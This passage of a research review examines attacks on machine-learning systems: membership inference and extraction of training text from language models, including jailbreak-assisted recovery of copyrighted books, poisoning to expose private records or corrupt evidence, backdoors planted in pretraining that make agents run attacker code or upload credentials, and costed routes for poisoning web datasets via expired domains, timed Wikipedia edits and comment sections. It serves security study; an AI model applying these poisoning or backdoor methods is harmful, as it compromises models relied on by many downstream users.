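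Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using models whose developers had published both the shuffled order of the training data and copies of the model saved during training. They took a copy saved part of the way through and used the text before that point as members and the text after it as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differed only by chance. Six published attacks then did little better than guessing. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none had an AUC significantly above 0.5. (The AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance.)

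Those attacks used little compute and didn't train shadow models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether an attacker with a very large compute budget could do better. They trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models per attack. When the target was trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, so LiRA clearly worked, but not well. For one model, half of the candidate texts were in the training set, and 287 of the 1,000 that LiRA rated most likely to be members were not.

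The attack became much more effective as one model made ten passes through its training data, with the AUC rising from 0.573 to 0.797. Bigger models were not consistently easier to attack when their training data grew with them.

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives several reasons why it is hard to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. A single example has little effect on a model trained on so many others, and an attacker can rarely collect data that matches the developer's. Membership is also hard to define for text, because a document outside the training set may share long passages with several documents in it.

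Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence about a single exposure in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, following the institute's own recipe and data order. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. They compared the result with the institute's original model, which had seen the same data except for the insertions and was a better comparison than a real attacker would ever have.

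In the main group of 4,832 pairs, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate. If one in 500 candidate documents were in the training data, more than 99% of the documents the attack flagged would be false alarms. Dividing each score by its estimated error raised the detection rate to 8.8%. Without a comparison model, the attacks performed close to chance. For comparison, a model retrained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well as the original. A determined attacker could therefore get near these results, but only with the developer's exact mix of data.

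Averages hide some people who are at much greater risk. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, they caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repeated papers were also much easier to detect:

| Times a paper appeared | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

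These figures are imprecise because they rest on about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. Evidence also adds up across documents. With a very close comparison model, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data. An author with dozens of articles online is therefore much easier to trace than someone who wrote one post.

If such a test were used in court, a careless comparison could easily appear to prove that a model had trained on a paper when it had only trained on similar ones. Inserting many scientific papers into the training data also made the model better at predicting papers it had never seen, and this side effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of including a particular paper.

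### Extraction from language models

The usual test of extraction, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Extraction, too, succeeds more often on passages that are repeated in the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports success rates of 0.8–0.9% for passages that occurred once and 45–49% for those that occurred ten or more times, though the second group had only 26 passages.

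The most striking results come from Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025 they tried to get copyrighted books out of four commercial systems. These are the shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they recovered almost word for word in their best runs:

| System | Share of the book |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% |
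| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% |

Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, while the other two needed a jailbreak. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each system, so the table isn't a fair comparison of their safety. They also tried ten other copyrighted books, and most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. A famous novel probably appears many times in the training data, in whole or in quotations, so these results are weak evidence that anyone could extract a private letter that appeared once.

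Training-data inference matters for copyright. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling, then under appeal, that both a model's output and the memorised text inside it can be infringing copies. In two US cases, by contrast, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not brought compelling evidence of copying in the models' outputs.

A model may also produce a training passage it hasn't memorised, because the passage was easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training text with similar text that the model can't have seen. Asked to complete Wikipedia passages with the next ten tokens, a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 succeeded on 7.54% of the passages in its training data and 1.84% of unseen passages, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were probably good guesses. Longer passages give much stronger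 evidence of memorisation. For 50 tokens of a book, a model can assign the true continuation a probability of one in 10²⁷, which is too low for any attacker to extract the passage by repeated prompting. That probability can still show that the model has memorised the text, because the probability for comparable unseen text is even lower.

Even when a model can reproduce a training passage, it may not do so reliably. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that for many works, a model might produce hundreds of inexact outputs for each exact 50-token extraction, although many of those are close copies.

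Hayes and colleagues found no link between how easily a text can be identified as a member and how easily it can be extracted. Of the 1,000 texts LiRA most confidently labelled as members, 713 really were, but none of those could be extracted in practice. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A good score on a membership test is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will reproduce somebody's data.

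### Poisoning other people's privacy

So far the attacker has only queried a finished model. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) found that an attacker who can also add a few training examples can infer other people's records much more easily.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a particular picture of a ship was in the training set. The attacker adds copies of the picture with a wrong label, such as "frog", so the model learns to call it a frog. The original, if present, becomes an outlier that strongly pushes the model towards "ship". Adding copies labelled "ship" wouldn't help, because the model would then recognise the picture whether or not the original was there.

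The method is perfectly accurate against a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the majority label among the k training examples most like it. With k = 5, the attacker adds four exact copies of the ship picture, two labelled "ship" and two "frog", and a slightly altered copy labelled "frog". If the original is in the training set, the five closest examples are the original and its four exact copies, and "ship" wins by three votes to two. If it isn't, the altered copy takes the fifth place and "frog" wins. One query is therefore enough to tell whether the original is in the training set, provided that no other training example is as close as the altered copy.

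The separation is less clean in neural networks, but poisoning still has a large effect. Before poisoning, confidence on one ship picture ranged from 99.98% to 100% in models that hadn't trained on it and from 99.99% to 100% in models that had. With 16 mislabelled copies added, the ranges were 0–2.4% for models that hadn't trained on the original and 0.4–28.5% for models that had, so any confidence above 2.4% indicated that the original was in the training data.

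Tramèr and colleagues tested three kinds of inference:

| Target | Poison added | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of a CIFAR-10 picture | 8 mislabelled copies | 7% caught | 59% caught |
| A person's gender in census-type data | 16 mislabelled copies | 1% caught | 30% caught |
| A six-digit secret in a language model | 64 inserted sentences | 9,018 guesses (median) | 230 guesses (median) |

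All the percentages are for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The gender result somewhat overstates the effect of poisoning, because the improved attack also used shadow models and the older attack didn't. Without poisoning, the older attack did worse than guessing from population statistics. The result for the secret required a strong attacker who could choose the text just before the secret.

Poisoning helped the attack most on the records that had been safest. Among the 5% of pictures hardest to identify, four mislabelled copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning also nearly removed the need for shadow models, which matters when the target model is too large for an attacker to imitate.

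In another experiment, the attacker supplied half of the training data and mislabelled all of it as one class, without targeting a particular victim. This raised the share of the other party's pictures that the attack identified from 9% to 16%. Two hospitals that train a model together could realistically face the same problem. Encryption keeps each hospital from seeing the other's files, but it doesn't stop one from choosing data that makes the finished model reveal more about the other's patients.

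The targeted attack requires the attacker to know the record, or something very like it, before training starts. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to hide the poison, so a developer who searched for identical pictures with conflicting labels would find it. Limiting each example's influence on training also weakened the attack considerably, and differential privacy would prevent it.

### Poisoning the evidence

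An attacker with access to training data can also make membership tests give wrong answers. In *What Really is a Member?* (2025), Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues consider a developer who honestly collects text from the web and a stranger who plants some of that text. Because exact matching is too strict for language, they count a document as a member if the training data contains anything sufficiently similar to it, by a measure the parties agree on.

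The attack exploits the gap between that measure and whatever the test responds to. An author could frame the developer by planting text that falls just outside the agreed definition but affects the model much as the author's own book would. The test would then indicate that the developer trained on the book, and the author could sue. An attacker could also make the test miss a real member by replacing a genuine match with another that leaves little trace in the model. Replacing a single document was enough to do this.

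Mangaokar and colleagues proved that a test's accuracy on clean data trades off against its resistance to such poisoning, and their attack pushed several existing tests well below chance. A judge wouldn't know about the poisoning, and so wouldn't know to correct the test by reversing its answers. Their experiments covered only fine-tuning, so it is less clear how well a stranger could poison a model's first, much larger round of training this way.

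### What training access adds

These results support the view that training access gives an attacker more power than query access. Someone who can poison a public model's training data can usually query the finished model too, so they can do everything an ordinary membership attacker can. The ordinary attacker can't plant a backdoor, turn a safe record into an outlier or corrupt the evidence in a copyright case.

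But attackers without training access can also combine methods. Liu and colleagues studied such combinations for attacks on finished models, deliberately leaving out training-time attacks. On CIFAR-10, they used adversarial examples to measure how much noise it took to change the model's answer, an amount that differs between members and non-members. This raised the accuracy of one membership attack from 66.4% to 85.1%. The accuracy of attribute inference rose from 50.0% to 89.4% when attackers first estimated the make-up of the training set. These are average accuracies, which can be high even when an attack can't identify anyone with confidence, so they aren't directly comparable with the gains from poisoning.

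Truth Serum also complicates the ranking because its attack uses poisoning to expose private data. Someone who ranks attacks by the access they exploit will count it as a reason to put poisoning first, while someone who ranks them by the harm they do can fairly count it as a reason to put inference first. Either way, a hospital choosing a partner to train a model with should check the partner's data, even if it cares only about its own patients' privacy.

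## The case against one ranking for all systems

The arguments for ranking poisoning, evasion or inference first each depend on a certain kind of system. Poisoning is most worrying where strangers can reach the training data, evasion where they can reach the inputs, and inference where the training set is small and sensitive. This suggests that the attacks can be ranked only for a given system. There is good evidence that systems differ enormously in what they expose. But systems that look separate often share a base model or a public dataset, so someone assessing only one of them can easily miss a weakness they share.

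### What outsiders can reach

The 2020 and 2022 surveys asked people which attacks worried them, while Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what their systems let third parties (anyone other than employees and clients) do. They recruited people who worked directly with models or data, not those who only used products like ChatGPT. About half had a model in production. Respondents with several projects answered for one.

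They then compared the answers with the access that each attack usually needs in the research literature:

| Attack | What an outsider needs | Systems that allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Inputs and weights | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |

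Outsiders could attempt black-box evasion on about five times as many systems as they could poison. A third of respondents (32.8%) let outsiders only submit inputs and see outputs, which permits evasion and membership inference but not direct poisoning. Another quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access to training data, inputs, weights or outputs. The main threats to those systems are probably employees and suppliers, so a ranking based on what outsiders can do is of little use for them.

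The amount of access matters too. Of 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier review, 13 had the attacker alter 10–30% of the training data, and the other three even more. In the survey, the public share of a system's training data was less often between 10% and 30% than above or below that range. Most of the black-box evasion methods they looked at needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range, while 15.5% allowed fewer than 100 queries and 15.6% allowed an unlimited number. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would therefore suit about 24% of the systems, while one that needs only a handful might suit 44%.

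Grosse and colleagues conclude that the words "where appropriate" in the EU AI Act's cybersecurity article are crucial, because not every threat applies to every system. They found no significant link between what respondents knew about AI security and how much access they gave, and suggest that the business model, application or industry may matter more. This seems plausible, since a shopping site has to accept reviews from strangers however much its engineers know about attacks.

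The survey measures how often an attack is possible, not how much harm it would do. The answers are self-reported and cover only the routes practitioners knew about, so the real exposure may be higher. The survey also dates from 2023, so it is a poor guide to today's agents.

Vassilev and colleagues call the level of risk that an organisation should tolerate "highly contextual". That is a weaker claim than saying that attacks can't be ranked, because two hospitals might accept different amounts of risk and still agree about which attack is worse. Showing that the ranking differs between systems requires estimates of the harm from each attack on particular systems.

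### Three systems with invented numbers

A simple estimate for one system over one year is

expected harm = a × s × n × d × h

where

- a is the probability that an attacker gets the access the attack needs
- s is the probability that the attack succeeds, given that access
- n is the number of people it affects per day
- d is the number of days it lasts, counting repeats
- h is the harm per case, meaning the harm to one person on one day.

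All the numbers in the next table are invented. One point of harm is roughly the harm to one person of losing a day's legitimate email. For the agent, "evasion" means prompt injection.

| System | Attack | a | s | n | d | h | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital scan classifier, closed in-house data | Poisoning | 0.001 | 0.8 | 2 | 100 | 500 | 80 |
| | Evasion | 0.02 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 500 | 20 |
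| | Inference | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | **200** |
| Spam filter, retrained daily on user reports | Poisoning | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10,000 | 2 | 1 | **4,000** |
| | Evasion | 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 300 | 0.1 | 2,700 |
| | Inference | 0.5 | 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Agent, pretrained on web text | Poisoning | 0.2 | 0.01 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| | Evasion | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 100 | **30,000** |
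| | Inference | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |

At the hospital, a successful backdoor would be the worst outcome, causing 100,000 points of harm compared with 10,000 for a successful leak. But inference ranks first because partner clinics can query the model every day, while only a few employees can access the training data. Poisoning would overtake inference if the chance of an attacker reaching the training data rose from 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 400.

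Anyone with an account can poison the spam filter by reporting legitimate mail as spam. A bad report affects every user, but only until the operator notices and retrains. Poisoning ranks first if the effect lasts two days. If the operator restored the previous filter within one day, poisoning's figure would fall to 2,000 and evasion would rank first.

For the agent, prompt injection ranks first because anybody can publish a web page for it to read. Strangers can also post text that ends up in the pretraining data, but that text then has to get past the developer's filters, survive post-training and produce something the attacker can use. The estimated chance of this in the table is 1%. If it were above 3%, poisoning would rank first. The finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor doesn't show which figure is closer to the true chance for a commercial agent.

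These reversals show that the order can differ between systems, but also that a ranking for a single system may be little better than a guess. If each of the five numbers is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 12. No first-place attack in the table leads second place by more than a factor of three. The estimate is more reliable for large gaps, such as the one between inference and the other attacks on the spam filter.

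### Scores for six real systems

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) applies a related formula to six real systems. The formula multiplies each attack's feasibility for a particular attacker, its success rate in published experiments and its impact on the system, and scales the result to a maximum of 10.

Evasion came first in five of the six systems. The exception was a system that steers traffic in a mobile network, where the attacker controlled a group of infected devices whose data fed into retraining. A backdoor attack scored 7.0 there, another poisoning attack 6.4 and the best evasion attack 5.5. The same type of backdoor attack scored only 1.5 against a system that ranks products in an online shop. Privacy attacks got their highest scores against an email security system, whose owner handled sensitive messages and had legal duties to protect them. An attack that reconstructs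 the training data scored 6.2 there.

Shapira and colleagues also give an example in which adding a defence changes the ranking. For a system that scores product reviews, the leading evasion attack had a score of 5.98. They assumed that adversarial training would cut the attack's success rate to 30%, which lowered its score to 1.80. An attack that slows the system down then ranked first, with a score of 2.85.

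Evasion came first in five of the six rankings, but this is weak support for a general ranking. The attackers were people such as sellers, reviewers and email senders, who could all submit inputs, so the choice of attacker favoured evasion. The success rates also come from a literature in which over 80% of the recorded attacks target integrity. The owners and a panel of three experts largely agreed with the rankings, but they gave their opinions after seeing them, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The difference between 7.0 and 1.5 for one type of attack is more informative, because the same method produced both scores.

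### Where expected harm misleads

In an average, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million points of harm counts the same as a certain loss of a thousand points, though a hospital could absorb the second every year and might not survive the first. Small probabilities are also the hardest to check against experience. If the true chance of a poisoning attack were 1% a year, the hospital would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. It couldn't tell from a decade without attacks whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%, and in the example that difference is enough to change the ranking.

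Irreversible harms have no natural duration. The table assigns a leaked diagnosis 1,000 days, but it may matter to the patient for life. If the duration is 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the expected harm from inference at the hospital rises from 200 to 2,000, and an attacker's chance of reaching the training data would have to exceed 2.5% for poisoning to have the greater expected harm. The formula also doesn't account for whether a mistake can be corrected. A misreading that a doctor catches in time is less harmful than one that leads to an operation, even if both errors stay in the system for the same number of days.

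The most serious problem is that attackers look for the weakest point and move when a defender strengthens it, while the formula treats a as a fixed property of the system, like the chance of a flood. If the spam filter's operator starts checking user reports, spammers may switch to disguising messages. Poisoning then falls down the list, but evasion does more harm than before, so the defence prevents less harm than the table predicts. It is more useful to estimate the harm again, assuming attackers know about the defence. Even then, separate rows can miss combined attacks, such as poisoning a model to expose somebody else's data.

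Attackers also care about their own costs and profits, which may have little to do with the harm to victims. An attack that does severe damage but earns nothing may attract only a few attackers. A shop has more reason to be reassured by this than a hospital or a government with enemies who want to cause damage.

### Shared models and data

People who defend a general ranking can reasonably reply that the hospital, which thinks strangers can't reach its training data, may have started from a model somebody else trained. In the 2023 survey, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned third-party models and only 24.3% said they used none. Attackers can also tamper with public data. Among respondents who said outsiders couldn't access their training data, more than a third took at least 5% of it from public sources, and one in ten took over three quarters. These shares are upper limits on what an attacker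 could poison, because an attacker would rarely control more than a small part of those sources. Still, the 6.6% figure for poisoning clearly leaves out a lot.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that usually no single organisation controls all the data behind a foundation model (a large model that others adapt for many purposes). Some datasets are lists of links to other people's servers. A company that downloads the finished model may not be able to inspect its weights for a backdoor the way it could inspect open-source code. Attackers can also prepare a model that behaves well in tests at full precision but becomes harmful when a user applies quantisation, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to save memory.

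Many systems are built on the same base models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models on Hugging Face and found that 161 base models accounted for 98,436 of them, or about 90%. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) describes a similar concentration in a larger network, where most models have few or no descendants. Many of the models counted may have hardly any users, so these counts don't show how many people one poisoned ancestor would reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that in commercial use, a small number of models serve healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can affect all of these sectors at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about agents built on the same few models.

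To spread this way, poison also has to survive later developers' changes. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a backdoored base model was fine-tuned on clean data, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on one test of agents and 100% of the time on another. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), fine-tuning on an unrelated news-classification task reduced a backdoor's success rate to about 40%. The fine-tuned model was almost exactly as accurate as one built on a clean base, so its new owner would have had little reason to suspect anything.

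If 1,000 hospitals each face an independent 0.1% chance of poisoning, the chance that at least one has a poisoned model is about 63%, and the number will almost never exceed five. If they all use the same base model and it is the only source of risk, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 have a poisoned model and a 99.9% chance that none does. The average is one hospital in either case, so each hospital's estimate can be correct. But the separate estimates miss that all the hospitals could fail together, leaving patients with nowhere else to go. They also miss that attackers have more reason to target a model used by 1,000 hospitals, which could easily push the chance of access past the 1 in 400 at which poisoning ranked first.

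But shared ancestry also helps evasion. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models from five developers and counted how many different attacks it took to get all eight to comply with a harmful request. The average was 5.4. It fell to 4.1 after they fine-tuned the models on outputs from one unpoisoned "teacher", DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from another, Claude Opus 4.6. Fine-tuning can also weaken each model individually, but that seems to explain only part of the drop. In a separate group of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15%.

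Systems that share data or a model don't always fail alike, either. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports that systems trained on shared data often gave the same people bad outcomes, but that using a shared foundation model didn't always make this worse.

The reply therefore works against anyone who considers only their own system, but it doesn't show that everyone should rank poisoning first. A hospital that includes the base model and public data in its estimate may still find that membership inference is the greater risk. The supplier of that base model, or a regulator responsible for all 1,000 hospitals, has much more reason to put poisoning first, because they have to worry about every hospital failing at once.

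## How much training data an attacker must control and can reach

The main objection to ranking poisoning first is that outsiders can rarely reach training data. The strength of this objection depends on how much poisoned data an attack needs and how much of it an outsider could place. For language models, planting a simple behaviour takes surprisingly little poisoned data, but planting the behaviour a serious attacker would want seems to take much more. The amount an outsider could place is less certain, because researchers estimate it from saved web pages and edit histories instead of attacking real sites.

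### Counting documents instead of percentages

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, and earlier work on pretraining assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of it. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 13 billion parameters should train on about 260 billion tokens of text, so this attacker would control 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If an attack's success depends on this share, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text.

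Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and on twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran every combination three times.

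Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed.

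The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one. The extra clean text did not protect it, which fits the theory of why triggers are easy to learn.

Souly and colleagues found the same result for a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in an experiment that used less compute. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with between 0.1% and 5% poison. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of their share of the data. The model needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in the same batches, perhaps because it needs enough separate training steps to learn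 the new behaviour. This does little to help a defender, because an outsider's documents would normally be scattered across batches anyway.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, where the attack trained models to answer harmful requests only when the request contained the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The pattern was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Souly and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

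If the number of documents needed is constant, poisoning gets easier as developers collect more text, because an attacker has more places to put 250 documents. But 13 billion parameters is small by commercial standards, and nobody has published a test of whether the number of documents stays constant for models many times larger.

### Harder behaviour takes more poison

Gibberish and unexpected German are convenient for researchers, who can measure both without further training, but they are of little use to an attacker, except perhaps a saboteur. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack from start to finish and left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more data.

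In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled. They gave each agent 32 tries at every request and counted the attack as successful if the agent wrote the malicious command at least once.

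With 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set poisoned, or about 500,000 short documents, the largest agent wrote the command for 92.7% of requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path and 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols placed in the agent's input. On a single try, the rates were 50.9% for the file path and 1.8% for the symbols. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes and both triggers.

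These are the results with the rare-string trigger, measured after all training was complete. The bottom row gives averages of three runs, and the other figures come from single runs:

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
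| About 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contain roughly as much text as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. Even with 2,500, the attack almost never worked. The agents had also been through post-training, unlike the gibberish models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results comes from the more complex behaviour and how much from the poison's effect fading during post-training.

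These runs also don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more for agents. The success rate for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 50,000 poisoned documents is far higher than the neighbouring results, including the 4.0% for models of the same size trained on ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger training set. Differences this erratic are probably mostly chance. Model size has a clearer effect: with 0.1% poison and the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. A much larger model might therefore need fewer poisoned documents than these did.

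In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested more thoroughly how many poisoned examples a fine-tuning attack needs. In 161 runs, they tried to train a 4-billion-parameter agent to secretly upload a user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. The backdoor never worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, but it usually did with about 1,000 or more.

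Near that threshold, success rates varied by chance from 23% to 99.7% across four runs with identical data. Too much poison also hurt the attack, because models trained on more poisoned than clean examples often misbehaved without the trigger. Only 7 of 27 such models misbehaved on less than 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with 31 of 36 when the poison did not outnumber the clean data. The attacker in this experiment publishes the model and controls all of its fine-tuning data, so the results measure how much poison is needed but not whether an outsider could supply it.

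The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple behaviour. An attacker who wants an agent to steal passwords would probably need at least thousands of documents, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

### Expired domains and timed edits

For years, most papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter some of the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do this that worked on the datasets of the time.

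One attack exploited the way many image collections are published. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, maintainers often publish a list of links and captions instead of the pictures, and anyone who wants to train on the collection downloads the pictures from those links. Some of the web domains on the list have expired by then, and whoever buys one decides what its links return. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of several hundred million images each, for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures.

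An attacker who buys an expired domain can change the pictures but not the captions. To test whether this was enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time. A similar attack to get a chosen picture flagged as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time. They also bought a few expired domains for each dataset and watched the traffic without serving any images. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

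The other method exploited the regular schedule on which Wikipedia's operators release copies of the encyclopedia, which developers use as training data. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but the copying process went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before it was copied. From past edit records, Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that 6.5% of such edits would have ended up in the English copy. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

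The $60 price does not apply to this method, where the attacker's main risk is getting caught. At a 6.5% success rate, placing 250 poisoned articles in one copy would take about 3,800 malicious edits within the day or so that the copying lasted. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia could block accounts or limit their edits well before an attacker made that many.

After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the image datasets added cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let a downloader reject any picture that has changed. This check also rejects many harmless pictures. Of 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. The others had mostly changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. Three newer datasets came out without fingerprints even after the first version of the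 paper had described the problem.

### From a comment to a training set

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set, so an attacker who edits Wikipedia can reach little of the data. About 97% of the documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore asked whether an attacker could get text into ordinary web pages through their comment sections. Earlier work had largely ignored the next step, in which developers extract the text from each page and discard most of it.

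They estimated the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

The 3.4% comes from a scan of 181,857 archived pages. To get the second figure, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in saved pages with their own and ran a standard program that strips out menus and other clutter. The last figure combines the pass rates of three filters used for Dolma 3. Rules about length, repetition and similar features let through 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality filter 47.1% of what was left. The planted comments made little difference, since 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed the same filters.

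At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set has to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

The figure is easy to misread, because it counts every page the attacker tries, including the 96.6% that have no comments. The number of comments posted would be much smaller:

250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300

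A page with comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comments, fewer than a quarter had a form that let people comment without an account. If the attacker can use only such pages, the number of pages to try rises to about 820,000.

Graf and colleagues did not post anything on real websites, so their estimate leaves out spam filters and moderators. A crawler also has to visit the page while the comment is still there. If only one comment in ten lasted that long, the attacker would have to post 63,000. Commercial developers may also use different crawlers and stricter filters than those behind Dolma 3.

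The 250 and 0.13% figures also come from experiments with very different texts. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens for the documents that produced gibberish. So 250 comments contain only about 3% as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker must try more than six million pages to get the roughly 8,400 comments needed into the training set. Moderators and filters would also spot long strings of random tokens much more easily than the fluent questions and answers that Graf and colleagues used.

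They also tested how such comments could affect a model by training models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included comments favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model, though most of the effect disappeared after instruction training. For a model of that size, 0.001% is about 10,000 comments, and placing them would take nearly eight million attempts at the estimated inclusion rate. Fewer comments might have had some effect, but Graf and colleagues did not test a lower share.

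Buying advertisements doesn't work, though it would be far simpler than posting thousands of comments. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements, because Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, before a browser loads the advertisements. Graf and colleagues then opened 10,000 pages in a real browser. About three quarters of the advertising slots displayed their content in separate frames that a text crawler could not read, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser.

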